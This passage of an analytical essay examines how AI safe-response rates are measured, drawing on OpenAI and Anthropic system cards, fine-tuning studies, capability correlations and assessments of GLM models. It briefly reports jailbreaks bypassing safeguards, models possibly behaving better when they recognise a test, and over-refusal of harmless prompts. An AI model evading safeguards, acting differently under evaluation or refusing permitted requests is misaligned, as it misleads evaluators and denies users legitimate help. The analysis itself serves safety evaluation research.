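Here $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the targeted category's safe-response rates before and after the work, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ are the untargeted category's. If the rate rises by 10 points for self-harm, the targeted category, and by 4 points for fraud, the untargeted one, the estimated effect of the work is 6 points. The method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the targeted work. Researchers can't observe this, so they usually check whether the two rates moved together in earlier periods.

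The October 2025 update to GPT-5 is a natural test case because OpenAI stated its purpose. OpenAI reports in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help the model recognize distress and guide people toward support. It estimates that this cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. The addendum compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 Instant in 13 categories. Four concern distress: mental health, emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and two kinds of self-harm. The other nine can serve as the untargeted group.

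| Category | August | October | Gain in points | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (targeted) | 0.273* | 0.926 | +65.3 | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (targeted) | 0.507* | 0.976 | +46.9 | −95% |
| Self-harm/intent (targeted) | 0.874 | 0.933 | +5.9 | −47% |
| Self-harm/instructions (targeted) | 0.805 | 0.890 | +8.5 | −44% |
| Sexual/exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | +12.5 | −58% |
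| Illicit/nonviolent | 0.720 | 0.800 | +8.0 | −29% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 | +12% |
| Average of all nine untargeted | 0.804 | 0.854 | +5.0 | −26% |

The last column is the change in the share of unsafe responses. For self-harm/intent, that share fell from 12.6% to 6.7%, a 47% reduction.

The self-harm/intent score rose by 5.9 points and the illicit/nonviolent score by 8.0. The estimated effect in points is therefore $5.9-8.0=-2.1$, which would mean that the targeted work did nothing or made matters slightly worse. But failures fell by 47% on self-harm/intent and by only 29% on illicit/nonviolent. If self-harm failures had also fallen by 29%, the October self-harm score would have been 0.910 instead of 0.933.

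The two measures give different results because the categories started at different levels. A category that started at 0.874 can gain at most 12.6 points, while mental health started at 0.273 and could gain more than 70. The percentage cut in failures seems the better measure here, since a general improvement is more likely to remove a similar share of failures in every category than to add a similar number of points. But it is unreliable when failures are few. The 12% increase in failures on extremism, for example, is about one more failure in every 120 conversations.

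The estimated effect depends just as much on which untargeted category is used for comparison. Measured in points, the effect on self-harm/intent is +6.7 when compared with extremism and −6.6 when compared with sexual/exploitative. Sexual/exploitative improved more than either self-harm category on both measures, even though OpenAI hadn't named it as an aim of the update.

The scores are also noisy. When OpenAI retested the same two versions for the GPT-5.1 card, the gain on illicit/nonviolent was 10.7 points instead of 8.0. That 2.7-point difference is larger than the 2.1 points that separate self-harm/intent from illicit/nonviolent here.

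The asterisks mark the two largest gains. OpenAI created the mental health and emotional reliance tests for the October launch and later ran the August version on them too, so both versions faced the same tests. But OpenAI had picked cases that its existing models were failing, which held down the August scores. A rise from 0.273 to 0.926 is far too large to come from selection alone, and the model surely improved on such cases. Still, the 65-point gain can't be compared fairly with the gains on older tests, which OpenAI had built around the failures of earlier models.

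On the older tests, it is hard to defend the assumption that targeted and untargeted categories would have changed by the same amount without the targeted work. Training a model to notice distress may make it more careful with other risky requests, so subtracting the untargeted gains would remove some of the training's benefit from the estimate. OpenAI may also have worked on sexual content and crime at the same time without saying so, in which case those categories were targeted too.

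The update also reduced failures outside distress, by 33% to 45% in every group of a separate jailbreak test covering crime, violence, hate and sexual content. General knowledge did not improve on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, where accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. One test is a narrow measure of capability, but the result fits better with broad safety training than with a generally more capable model.

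### The May and June 2026 updates

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice within about two months of its launch, and the scores moved much more selectively than they had in October. These are the figures from OpenAI's August 2026 card, which puts all three versions through the same tests:

| Test | Launch | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
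| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 |
| Self-harm, requests with images | 0.868 | 0.894 | 0.938 |
| Sexual | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

In May, failures on sexual content fell from 16.4% to 1.1% and failures on gore roughly halved, but self-harm failures fell by only a fifth. In June, failures on the standard self-harm test halved and those in simulated conversations fell by more than three-quarters, while failures on sexual content rose from 1.1% to 3.0%.

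Difference-in-differences gives a clearer result for June than for October. The standard self-harm score rose by 6.2 points while the other seven categories in that test fell by an average of 0.9, so the estimated effect is 7.1 points. Failure rates also show a relative improvement in self-harm, where failures halved while the average failure rate in the other seven categories rose. A general rise in capability would not be expected to improve the self-harm score this much while the sexual content score got worse.

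A change to the tests also can't easily explain the pattern, because OpenAI tested the three versions for a single table. A new filter can't easily explain it either, because these tests leave system-level safeguards off.

OpenAI doesn't say alongside these scores what it changed in either update or which category it meant to improve. The idea that the June update targeted self-harm is therefore an inference from the scores. That inference is risky because one of the eight categories will rise the most, and a reader can decide afterwards that it was the target. Luck is unlikely, though, because self-harm scores rose in three separate tests. The score on a fourth test, of self-harm responses to users under 18, fell slightly from 0.982 to 0.977, but it had little room to rise.

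The same table shows how scores changed between versions when OpenAI had named no target. From GPT-5.3 Instant to the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the score fell by 20.8 points for gore and 5.2 for sexual content, rose by 2.3 for nonviolent illicit behaviour, and hardly changed for self-harm. These categories do not move together by default, so a difference of two or three points between a targeted and an untargeted category, like those in October 2025, is weak evidence that the targeted work caused the gain. The June estimate is larger but still well within the range of these earlier changes, and the agreement between the self-harm tests supports it more than the comparison between categories does.

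A later, more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost some of the June gain. It scored 0.901 in the simulated self-harm conversations, significantly below the June version's 0.967. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. If the simulation result is right, it suggests that gains from targeted work can fail to carry over to a later model, and that a developer may need to repeat the work.

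### Training a model on five chosen harms

An outside research team can name its targets in advance and change only the safety training. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) did this in *PSYCHOSAFE* with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model.

The researchers gathered 54,109 potentially harmful prompts from 16 public datasets and grouped their risk labels into clusters. They chose five clusters in which a refusal ought to also offer support: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. The choice depended partly on whether psychologists already had short interventions for the problem. This left 8,019 prompts, of which 2,578 concerned suicide and self-harm and only 326 concerned sexual crimes.

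For these prompts the researchers wrote 14 model responses, each designed to suit many prompts in the same cluster. Every response declines supportively, offers a calming or self-help step, refers the person to outside help, and closes with a short supportive message. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on 7,019 of the prompt-response pairs. This training adjusted a small number of added parameters and left the original model unchanged.

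| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses held-out prompts from the five clusters | 90.6% | 100.0% |
| Refers the person to outside help, same prompts | 64.8% | 99.8% |
| Relevance to the person's situation, scored 1 to 5 | 3.90 | 3.37 |
| Complies with harmful requests in SORRY-Bench | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Refuses unsafe prompts in XSTest | 59.0% | 17.0% |
| Refuses harmless prompts in XSTest | 13.2% | 3.6% |
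| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 84.4% | 80.2% |

The first three rows come from 500 prompts that the researchers had set aside, 100 from each cluster. An AI grader marked the responses. The training had the intended effect on these prompts but made the responses somewhat less relevant. The fine-tuned model tended to fall back on a generic crisis script, and sometimes treated a victim or a witness as someone planning the harm.

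SORRY-Bench covers much more than the five clusters, with 440 harmful instructions in 44 categories. Excluding 37 instructions that also appeared in the training data, compliance fell to zero after fine-tuning. It also averaged zero across 19 kinds of rewording, which had raised the original model's compliance to 25.4%. The model's general knowledge score fell by about four points over the same fine-tuning, so a gain in capability cannot explain the drop in compliance.

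This result also shows a weakness of difference-in-differences. Fine-tuning was the only change, and failures fell by 100% in both targeted and untargeted categories, so comparing the two would suggest that the training had no effect. The broad gains in OpenAI's October update could also come from targeted training whose effect spread to other categories, although a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 14 stock responses is a poor proxy for GPT-5.

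XSTest gave almost the opposite result. It pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, with similarly worded prompts that really are dangerous. The fine-tuned model refused fewer of both, and its refusal rate on the unsafe prompts dropped from 59% to 17%. A developer who had looked only at SORRY-Bench would have concluded that the model now refused everything harmful. Barmina and colleagues think the model treated XSTest's short, unfamiliar prompts as outside what it had trained on. The true loss of safety may be smaller than 42 points, because a missing refusal isn't always a harmful response and the two benchmarks used different AI graders.

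When given the same guidance in a long system prompt instead, the original model refused 78.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but also 24% of the harmless ones. Barmina and colleagues recommend more varied training data. For now, they consider the approach best suited to services such as crisis platforms, where the operator knows which risks to expect.

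## The view that more capable models are safer models

The fine-tuned model in *PSYCHOSAFE* sometimes treated a victim as someone planning the harm. More safety training might fix that mistake, but a model that understood the conversation better might not have made it. Newer models read context better and can reason about what a policy requires, which could explain some of the gains in safe-response rates.

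### Intent that no single message gives away

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has found a new home for his dog. A few messages later he asks for help wording a letter to his sister, and then he asks how many of his sleeping tablets would be too many. Each message is ordinary on its own, and pharmacists answer the last question every day. The model has to consider all three together to detect that he may be planning suicide.

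OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, although the whole conversation can. The model has to notice the signs and calm the situation. OpenAI reports significant gains on every set of these conversations.

OpenAI also ran the same prompts with safety context, the safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. With safety context on, the model might receive information that the man talked last week about wanting to die, which no model could infer from today's messages alone. Any gain from switching it on therefore comes from the extra information. Measuring the effect of a better model requires comparing Astra with an older model when both have only the current conversation.

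Reasoning could also help because, OpenAI says, it lets its models follow specific guidelines and policies. A policy on medicines might allow general safety advice but forbid naming a lethal dose. A weak model may react to the word "tablets", while a model that reasons can identify which rule applies to this man. Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, as expected if it interprets requests more accurately. Yuan and colleagues favor the explanation that GPT-5 improved because safe-completion training works better in a stronger model, which fits the same view.

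### Turning capability into one number

If capability produces safety, more capable models should generally score higher on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a method to check this. They worried that a developer could train a bigger model and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety.

They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then found the weighting of the benchmarks that best separates the models. The capability score of model $i$ is its weighted total:

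$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,\frac{B_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the model's result on benchmark $j$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of all models' results on it, and $w_j$ is its weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model for its time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

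Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. If there are $m$ models with no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is +1 if the capability and safety rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if three models rank 1, 2, 3 on capability and 2, 1, 3 on safety, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho=1-12/24=0.5$.

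If a safety benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, they could rise without any safety work. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at that level behaves much like another capability test.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
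|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Understands text despite typos and rewording | 0.66 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Withholds harmful help | −0.31 |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by an AI attacker (TAP) | Withholds harmful help | −0.43 |
| HarmBench with computer-generated suffixes (GCG) | Withholds harmful help | −0.28 |

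The HarmBench rows come closest to measuring a safe-response rate, and they don't support the view that more capable models are safer. If anything, jailbreaks succeeded more often against the more capable models. But with 26 models, a correlation must be about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant, so two of the three negative correlations are consistent with no relationship. Weaker models may also have looked robust because they couldn't follow an elaborate jailbreak, or couldn't write anything useful when they did.

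These results are now dated, since they cover only models from 2024 and earlier. They also include only requests with a jailbreak attached. Ren and colleagues advised rechecking the correlations as developers adopt new training techniques.

### Recognising harm and declining to help with it

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on several safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads the record of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Models with higher scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, tended to label the records more accurately. The correlation was 0.71, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally in the accuracy score.

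AgentHarm measures whether a model will do harm when told to. It gives the model 44 harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each task the model completes. Wang and colleagues list results for 18 models, along with their scores on GPQA, the science test that the UK AI Security Institute used in its own comparison. In these results, the rank correlation between GPQA score and safety on AgentHarm is only about 0.12.

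That low figure hides some strong patterns within companies:

| Developer | Models, from lowest to highest GPQA score | Safety on AgentHarm, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, o3-mini | 0.31, 0.42, 0.47, 0.51, 0.60, 0.77 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89, 0.78, 0.39 |
| Mistral | Mistral Nemo, Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral Large | 0.35, 0.24, 0.24 |

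OpenAI's six models rank in the same order on both tests. The probability of either a perfect match or a perfect reversal by chance is 1 in 360, so this is good evidence for the capability view. GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions were released together, so a later release date can't explain why the larger ones were safer. The pattern also appears even though AgentHarm's scoring favors weak models, which count as safe when they attempt a harmful task and fail.

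Meta's and Mistral's models show the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest safety score of all 18 models and one of the lowest GPQA scores, though its safety score may be high partly because it failed at tasks it did not refuse. Groups of three are also too small to establish a trend. Even with seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks ($\rho=-0.64$) that disappeared with 18 ($\rho=0.02$).

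Safety on AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for how much the models know. The interval around that figure is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but models seem to differ in their willingness to help with harm in a way that tests of knowledge don't capture.

A larger analysis points the same way. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, treated up to 192 models like pupils sitting eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, which exam designers use, estimates each model's underlying tendency $\theta$ from the prompts it handles well:

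$$P(\text{good response})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $a$ is how sharply the prompt separates models above that level from models below it. If one trait such as capability drove every kind of safety, a model's $\theta$ on one benchmark would predict its $\theta$ on the rest. But a single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

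Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. TruthfulQA is one of the two benchmarks behind the truthfulness factor, and Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores closely track capability. Together, these results suggest that capability has little to do with how strictly a model refuses, although the studies scored TruthfulQA differently.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found an equally weak link between safety and human preference. Its measure of how safely models behave as agents had a correlation of about 0.10 with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top on LMArena but among the least safe models in the benchmark.

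### Newer models receive more of everything

Correlations like these cannot show whether capability itself makes models safer, because developers don't assign safety training at random. Within one company, each new model tends to be more capable than the last and to have more safety training, so capability would correlate with safety even if only the training mattered. Between companies, the amount of safety work varies for reasons unrelated to capability. That variation could hide a real effect of capability, as it seems to among the 18 models on AgentHarm.

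OpenAI's August 2026 card contains a neat example of the first problem. HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of AI, serves here as the measure of capability:

| Model | HealthBench Professional | Self-harm, standard test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.9 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch | 38.4 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.1 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.0 | 0.934 |

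The rank correlation is 0.8, but a chart of these four models would overstate the evidence that better medical knowledge leads to safer responses about self-harm. The whole gain had already come from the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, and the June update's selective effect suggests targeted work. OpenAI gives no HealthBench score for the June version, so its capability may also have risen.

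The same problem limits what Astra's results on implicit intent can show. OpenAI made training changes that may explain the model's resistance to jailbreaks, and it also built its protections for users under 18 into the later stages of training. Any of these changes could have made Astra more sensitive to signs of distress or violence.

Filters also complicate comparisons between models from different companies. In December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that includes a plot of refusal rate against intelligence. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company's testers reach proprietary models through the developers' own services, and run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers. A proprietary model could therefore show a higher refusal rate because of a filter unrelated to its intelligence.

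### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna

A fairer test compares two models of different capability that one developer released at the same time. In August 2026 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for everyone else. Sol is clearly more capable. It scored almost ten points higher than Luna on HealthBench Professional, and it made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three of OpenAI's sets of test prompts. Luna matched that reduction on one set and made about 30% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the other two.

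| Test | Sol | Luna | Luna minus Sol, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 54.0 | 44.1 | −9.9 |
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.934 | 0.932 | −0.2 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.901 | 0.911 | +1.0 |
| Self-harm, requests with images | 0.923 | 0.909 | −1.4 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.997 | 0.990 | −0.7 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.959 | 0.957 | −0.2 |
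| Sexual | 0.914 | 0.974 | +6.0 |
| Gore | 0.765 | 0.865 | +10.0 |
| Average of all eight standard categories | 0.922 | 0.947 | +2.4 |

The two models score almost the same on self-harm and crime. On nonviolent illicit behaviour, the gap is about one failure versus three in roughly 300 conversations. The smaller model did better on sexual content and gore.

OpenAI reports statistical significance only for comparisons with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, not for Sol against Luna. But Sol scored significantly lower than that version on sexual content, by 5.6 points, so Luna's 6.0-point lead over Sol is probably real too.

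Comparing these two models avoids several of the usual confounds, because OpenAI released both in the same month and gave them the same tests with system-level safeguards off. If capability alone raised safe-response rates, Sol should have the higher rates, but it does not.

The result still doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way. This left out most of the extended reasoning that is supposed to help a model apply a policy. Luna may also already be capable enough to recognise the risks in these conversations, in which case Sol's extra capability wouldn't help. And OpenAI doesn't say whether the two models had the same safety training. If it gave Luna more, or trained Luna to imitate a safer model's responses, the training could have made up for a disadvantage caused by Luna's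 lower capability.

Other comparisons within model families give similar results. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's actual circumstances, scores models separately on capability and on avoiding harm, with higher harm-avoidance scores meaning safer responses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 on capability and 0.11 on avoiding harm. Claude Fable 5.1 also had a lower harmless response rate on single requests than older Claude models.

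### GLM-5.2, a capable model with few refusals

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall capability is close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models on hacking tasks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

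GLM-5.2's safeguards were much further behind the frontier than its capabilities. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave the model a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military or terrorist uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it.

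CAISI's results are more mixed. Its testers wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's code engine with no stated malicious purpose. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

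SaferAI and CAISI therefore agree about tasks in which nobody states a harmful aim. If more capable models are safer, capability should help most in these tasks, because the model has to infer the danger itself. GLM-5.2 understood browser security well enough to make progress on the attacks, so a lack of technical understanding can't be the whole reason it complied. It may have had little training to refuse such work. Security researchers also build attacks like these for legitimate reasons, so never refusing them is a weaker sign of danger than never refusing openly criminal requests.

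Part of the gap also comes from how CAISI ran the comparison. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on, and ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. This fairly represents what an attacker would face, but it mixes the models' behaviour with the effect of the filters.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is even better at hacking, but it did not close the gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

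### Capability as necessary but not sufficient

A defender of the capability view can accept all of this and reply that capability is necessary for good responses without being enough to produce them. The model has to recognise the risk, which takes understanding, and then respond safely, which takes training. Let $r$ be the chance that the model recognises the risk in a request, $w$ the chance that it responds safely when it does, and $u$ the chance that it responds safely when it doesn't. The safe-response rate is then

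$$S=rw+(1-r)u$$

Improving recognition by $\Delta r$ raises the rate by $\Delta r\,(w-u)$. The difference $w-u$ is large if safety training has made the model respond very differently once it recognizes a risk, but near zero if the model helps regardless, in which case better recognition barely changes the rate.

Suppose a small model recognises hidden suicidal intent 60% of the time and a large one 90% of the time, and that either responds safely 30% of the time when it misses the signs. These figures are made up:

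| | Small model ($r=0.6$) | Large model ($r=0.9$) | Gain from capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little safety training ($w=0.35$) | 33.0% | 34.5% | 1.5 points |
| Thorough safety training ($w=0.95$) | 69.0% | 88.5% | 19.5 points |

In this example, training adds 36 points to the small model and 54 to the large one. Capability and training each make the other more effective, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the improvement. Capability should matter little for blunt requests. Almost any current model can tell that a request for a phishing email is risky, so $r$ is close to 1 for both models and the rate depends on $w$.

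The reply fits much of the evidence. Wang and colleagues found that recognition of harm rises with knowledge but safety on harmful tasks hardly does, as expected if $r$ depends on capability and $w$ mostly on the developer. On this account, GLM-5.2 would have a high $r$ and a low $w$, at least for hacking. Sol and Luna would be similarly trained models that both recognise most of the risks in OpenAI's tests.

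But the reply is hard to prove wrong, since any capable model that behaves badly can be said to have had too little safety training. Testing it would take a small model and a large one, each with and without the same safety training, on conversations where the user's intent is hidden. If the reply is right, the training should help the large model more. Yuan and colleagues' matched pair covers only part of this design.

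Capability also makes the remaining failures worse. Ren and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between models' capability and their knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A safe-response rate counts failures by weak and strong models equally, even though a strong model's instructions are more likely to work.

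## The view that changes in the tests produce much of the gain

If testers change the prompts, the policy or the grader, a safe-response rate can rise while the model stays the same. It can also rise because testers built the test around an older model's mistakes, because the new model was trained on similar prompts, or because it behaves better when it recognises a test. On this view, these effects account for much of the reported progress.

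### One model with two scores

In May 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 0.827 on hate and 0.878 on self-harm. In August it gave the same launch version 1.000 on hate and 0.844 on self-harm. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable".

Within one table, OpenAI runs every model on the same prompts and marks the responses with the same grader and policy. A difference between two columns therefore comes from the models or from chance. Between tables, any part of the test may have changed. A model that appears in both tables makes it possible to separate the two kinds of change:

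$$A_{\text{new}}-M_{\text{old}}=(A_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{old}})+(A_{\text{old}}-M_{\text{old}})$$

Here $M$ is a score from the May card and $A$ a score from the August card. The old model is GPT-5.5 Instant at launch, and the new one is GPT-5.6 Sol. The left side is the gain that a reader would see by putting the two cards side by side. The first bracket is the difference between the models on the August test, and the second is the effect of changing the test. In percentage points:

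| Test | Apparent gain | Difference between models | Effect of the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | +15.5 | −1.8 | +17.3 |
| Sexual | +10.8 | +7.8 | +3.0 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Gore | +6.2 | +16.1 | −9.9 |
| Self-harm, standard test | +5.6 | +9.0 | −3.4 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | −1.2 | +6.2 | −7.4 |
| Self-harm, requests with images | −5.9 | +5.5 | −11.4 |
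| Average of all eight standard categories | +6.5 | +5.9 | +0.6 |

A direct comparison of the two cards shows a large gain on hate and a fall on self-harm requests with images. When both models are scored on the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on hate and better on self-harm requests with images. Across the eight standard categories, however, the new tests account for only 0.6 points of the 6.5-point average gain, because they raised GPT-5.5 Instant's score in three categories, lowered it in four and left one unchanged.

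OpenAI doesn't list what it changed between May and August, but the scores give some evidence. All six hate scores in the August table match zero, one or two failures in 57 conversations, but no whole number of failures in 57 gives May's 0.827, so the set of conversations must have changed. The merger of harassment into hate can't be the reason, because OpenAI had already made it by May. The extremism scores in both cards fit a set of 53 conversations, yet GPT-5.3 Instant went from no failures to three. If the conversations were the same, the difference came from the grader, the policy, an update to the model or chance. Self-harm scores for GPT-5.5 Instant fell on all three kinds of test, which suggests a stricter policy or grader for self-harm.

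The calculation assumes that a new test shifts every model's score by the same amount, which isn't quite true. GPT-5.3 Instant also appears in both cards, and its hate score rose by 9.6 points, compared with 17.3 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Both models reached the maximum in August, so the 7.7-point gap between them in May disappeared. In most other categories the gap remained. On sexual content, GPT-5.5 Instant trailed GPT-5.3 Instant by 5.1 points in May and 5.2 in August. On nonviolent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.5 Instant led by 3.0 points and then by 2.3. Differences between models within a table are much more stable than the scores, as long as neither model is near 100%.

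### Stricter graders and a more persuasive user

Anthropic explains its changes in more detail. Its test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm changed at least twice in the first half of 2026, and several models went through more than one version. These are the appropriate response rates without a system prompt, from four of its cards:

| Model | Opus 4.6 card | Mythos Preview card (April) | Opus 4.8 card | Mythos 5 card (June) |
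|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 64% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 94% | 54% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | | 58% | 61% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | | | 54% |

For the April card, Anthropic rewrote the grader to catch two faults its reviewers had noticed in earlier models. The models sometimes took too long to mention crisis services and sometimes validated a user's reluctance to seek help. Anthropic also split the grader into separate versions for suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.6 scored 82% in Anthropic's original card and 64% in the April card, a drop at the edge of the margin of error.

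Mythos Preview scored 94% in the same April table, 30 points above Opus 4.6. Anthropic evidently marked both models by the new rules, since it notes that the older models' results differ from earlier cards because of updates to the tests. The lead would have been only 12 points if it had reused the old 82% for Opus 4.6. The change of grader therefore can't have produced the 30-point lead in the simple way that a change of test produced the apparent gain on hate. However, Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview to avoid the faults that the new grader checks for, in which case the gain would be real but might be narrow.

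The lead disappeared after the next change to the tests. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.1 both to play the user and to grade the conversation. The new simulated user is more persuasive and more technically detailed when it pushes for harmful help. The new grader is slightly stricter, and Anthropic also recalibrated a few of the scoring rubrics. The same Mythos Preview model now scored 54%, down 40 points. Some of that fall may date from the release of Opus 4.7, which came between the two cards.

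Sonnet 4.6 lost only 6 points over the same period, going from 18 points behind Mythos Preview to 16 points ahead. The margin of error on that 34-point swing is about 24 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Mythos Preview probably performed well with the older simulated user and badly with the new one. Giving two models the same test allows a fair comparison on that test, but a different test can reverse their order.

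In June, Anthropic ran largely the same tests again, and Mythos Preview scored 70%. The 16-point rise is within the margin of error of 19 points. Anthropic had also begun to report its Mythos models only with thinking on, which may have contributed to the rise. Mythos 5 scored 54% in the same table, 16 points below Mythos Preview, and this difference is again within the margin of error. The fall would be 40 points if Mythos 5 were compared with the 94% from April instead.

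Anthropic's test of single harmful requests became stricter too. According to Anthropic, the old grader tended to give very high or very low marks, so moderate violations could pass as harmless. The new grader gives more middling marks and catches these violations. In June, Anthropic also replaced some of the prompts about violence with ones that focus less on rhetoric and more on planning and logistics. Sonnet 4.6's failure rate rose from 1.5% in April to 1.8% with the new grader and 2.3% in June, although the model had not changed.

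These revisions are the best argument against the view that changes in the tests produce much of the gain. Anthropic has mostly made its tests harder, so anyone comparing scores from different cards would tend to underestimate its newer models.

An overall rate can also change when the mix of topics changes. In April, Anthropic added prompts about illegal drugs to its single-request test. Mythos Preview mishandled more than a quarter of them, while Opus 4.6 mishandled fewer than 5%. Mythos Preview trailed Opus 4.6 by 1.4 points overall, and the new category accounts for nearly all of that gap.

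### Tests built from an older model's failures

Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of all prompts, and their failures are independent. The models are equally safe, but on a test made up of the prompts the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 90%. If their failures didn't overlap at all, the new model would score 100%.

Real models share many weaknesses, which makes the false gain smaller. But if a new model is only as safe as the old one and fails on 60% of the prompts that the old one failed, it still scores 40% on this test, compared with 0% for the old one.

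OpenAI builds its hard sets from such failures, but reruns the old models for each table. To see how much that helps, suppose the old model always fails half of the prompts in a set, and handles the other half about 95% of the time but happened to fail them when the tester was collecting cases. On a second run, it fails the first half again and passes nearly all of the second, so its score rises from 0% to about 47%. The new model, with the same overall failure rate, still scores 90%. Rerunning the old model therefore cuts the false gain from 90 points to about 43. If every failure had been bad luck, the old model would also have scored 90% on the second run, and there would be no bias.

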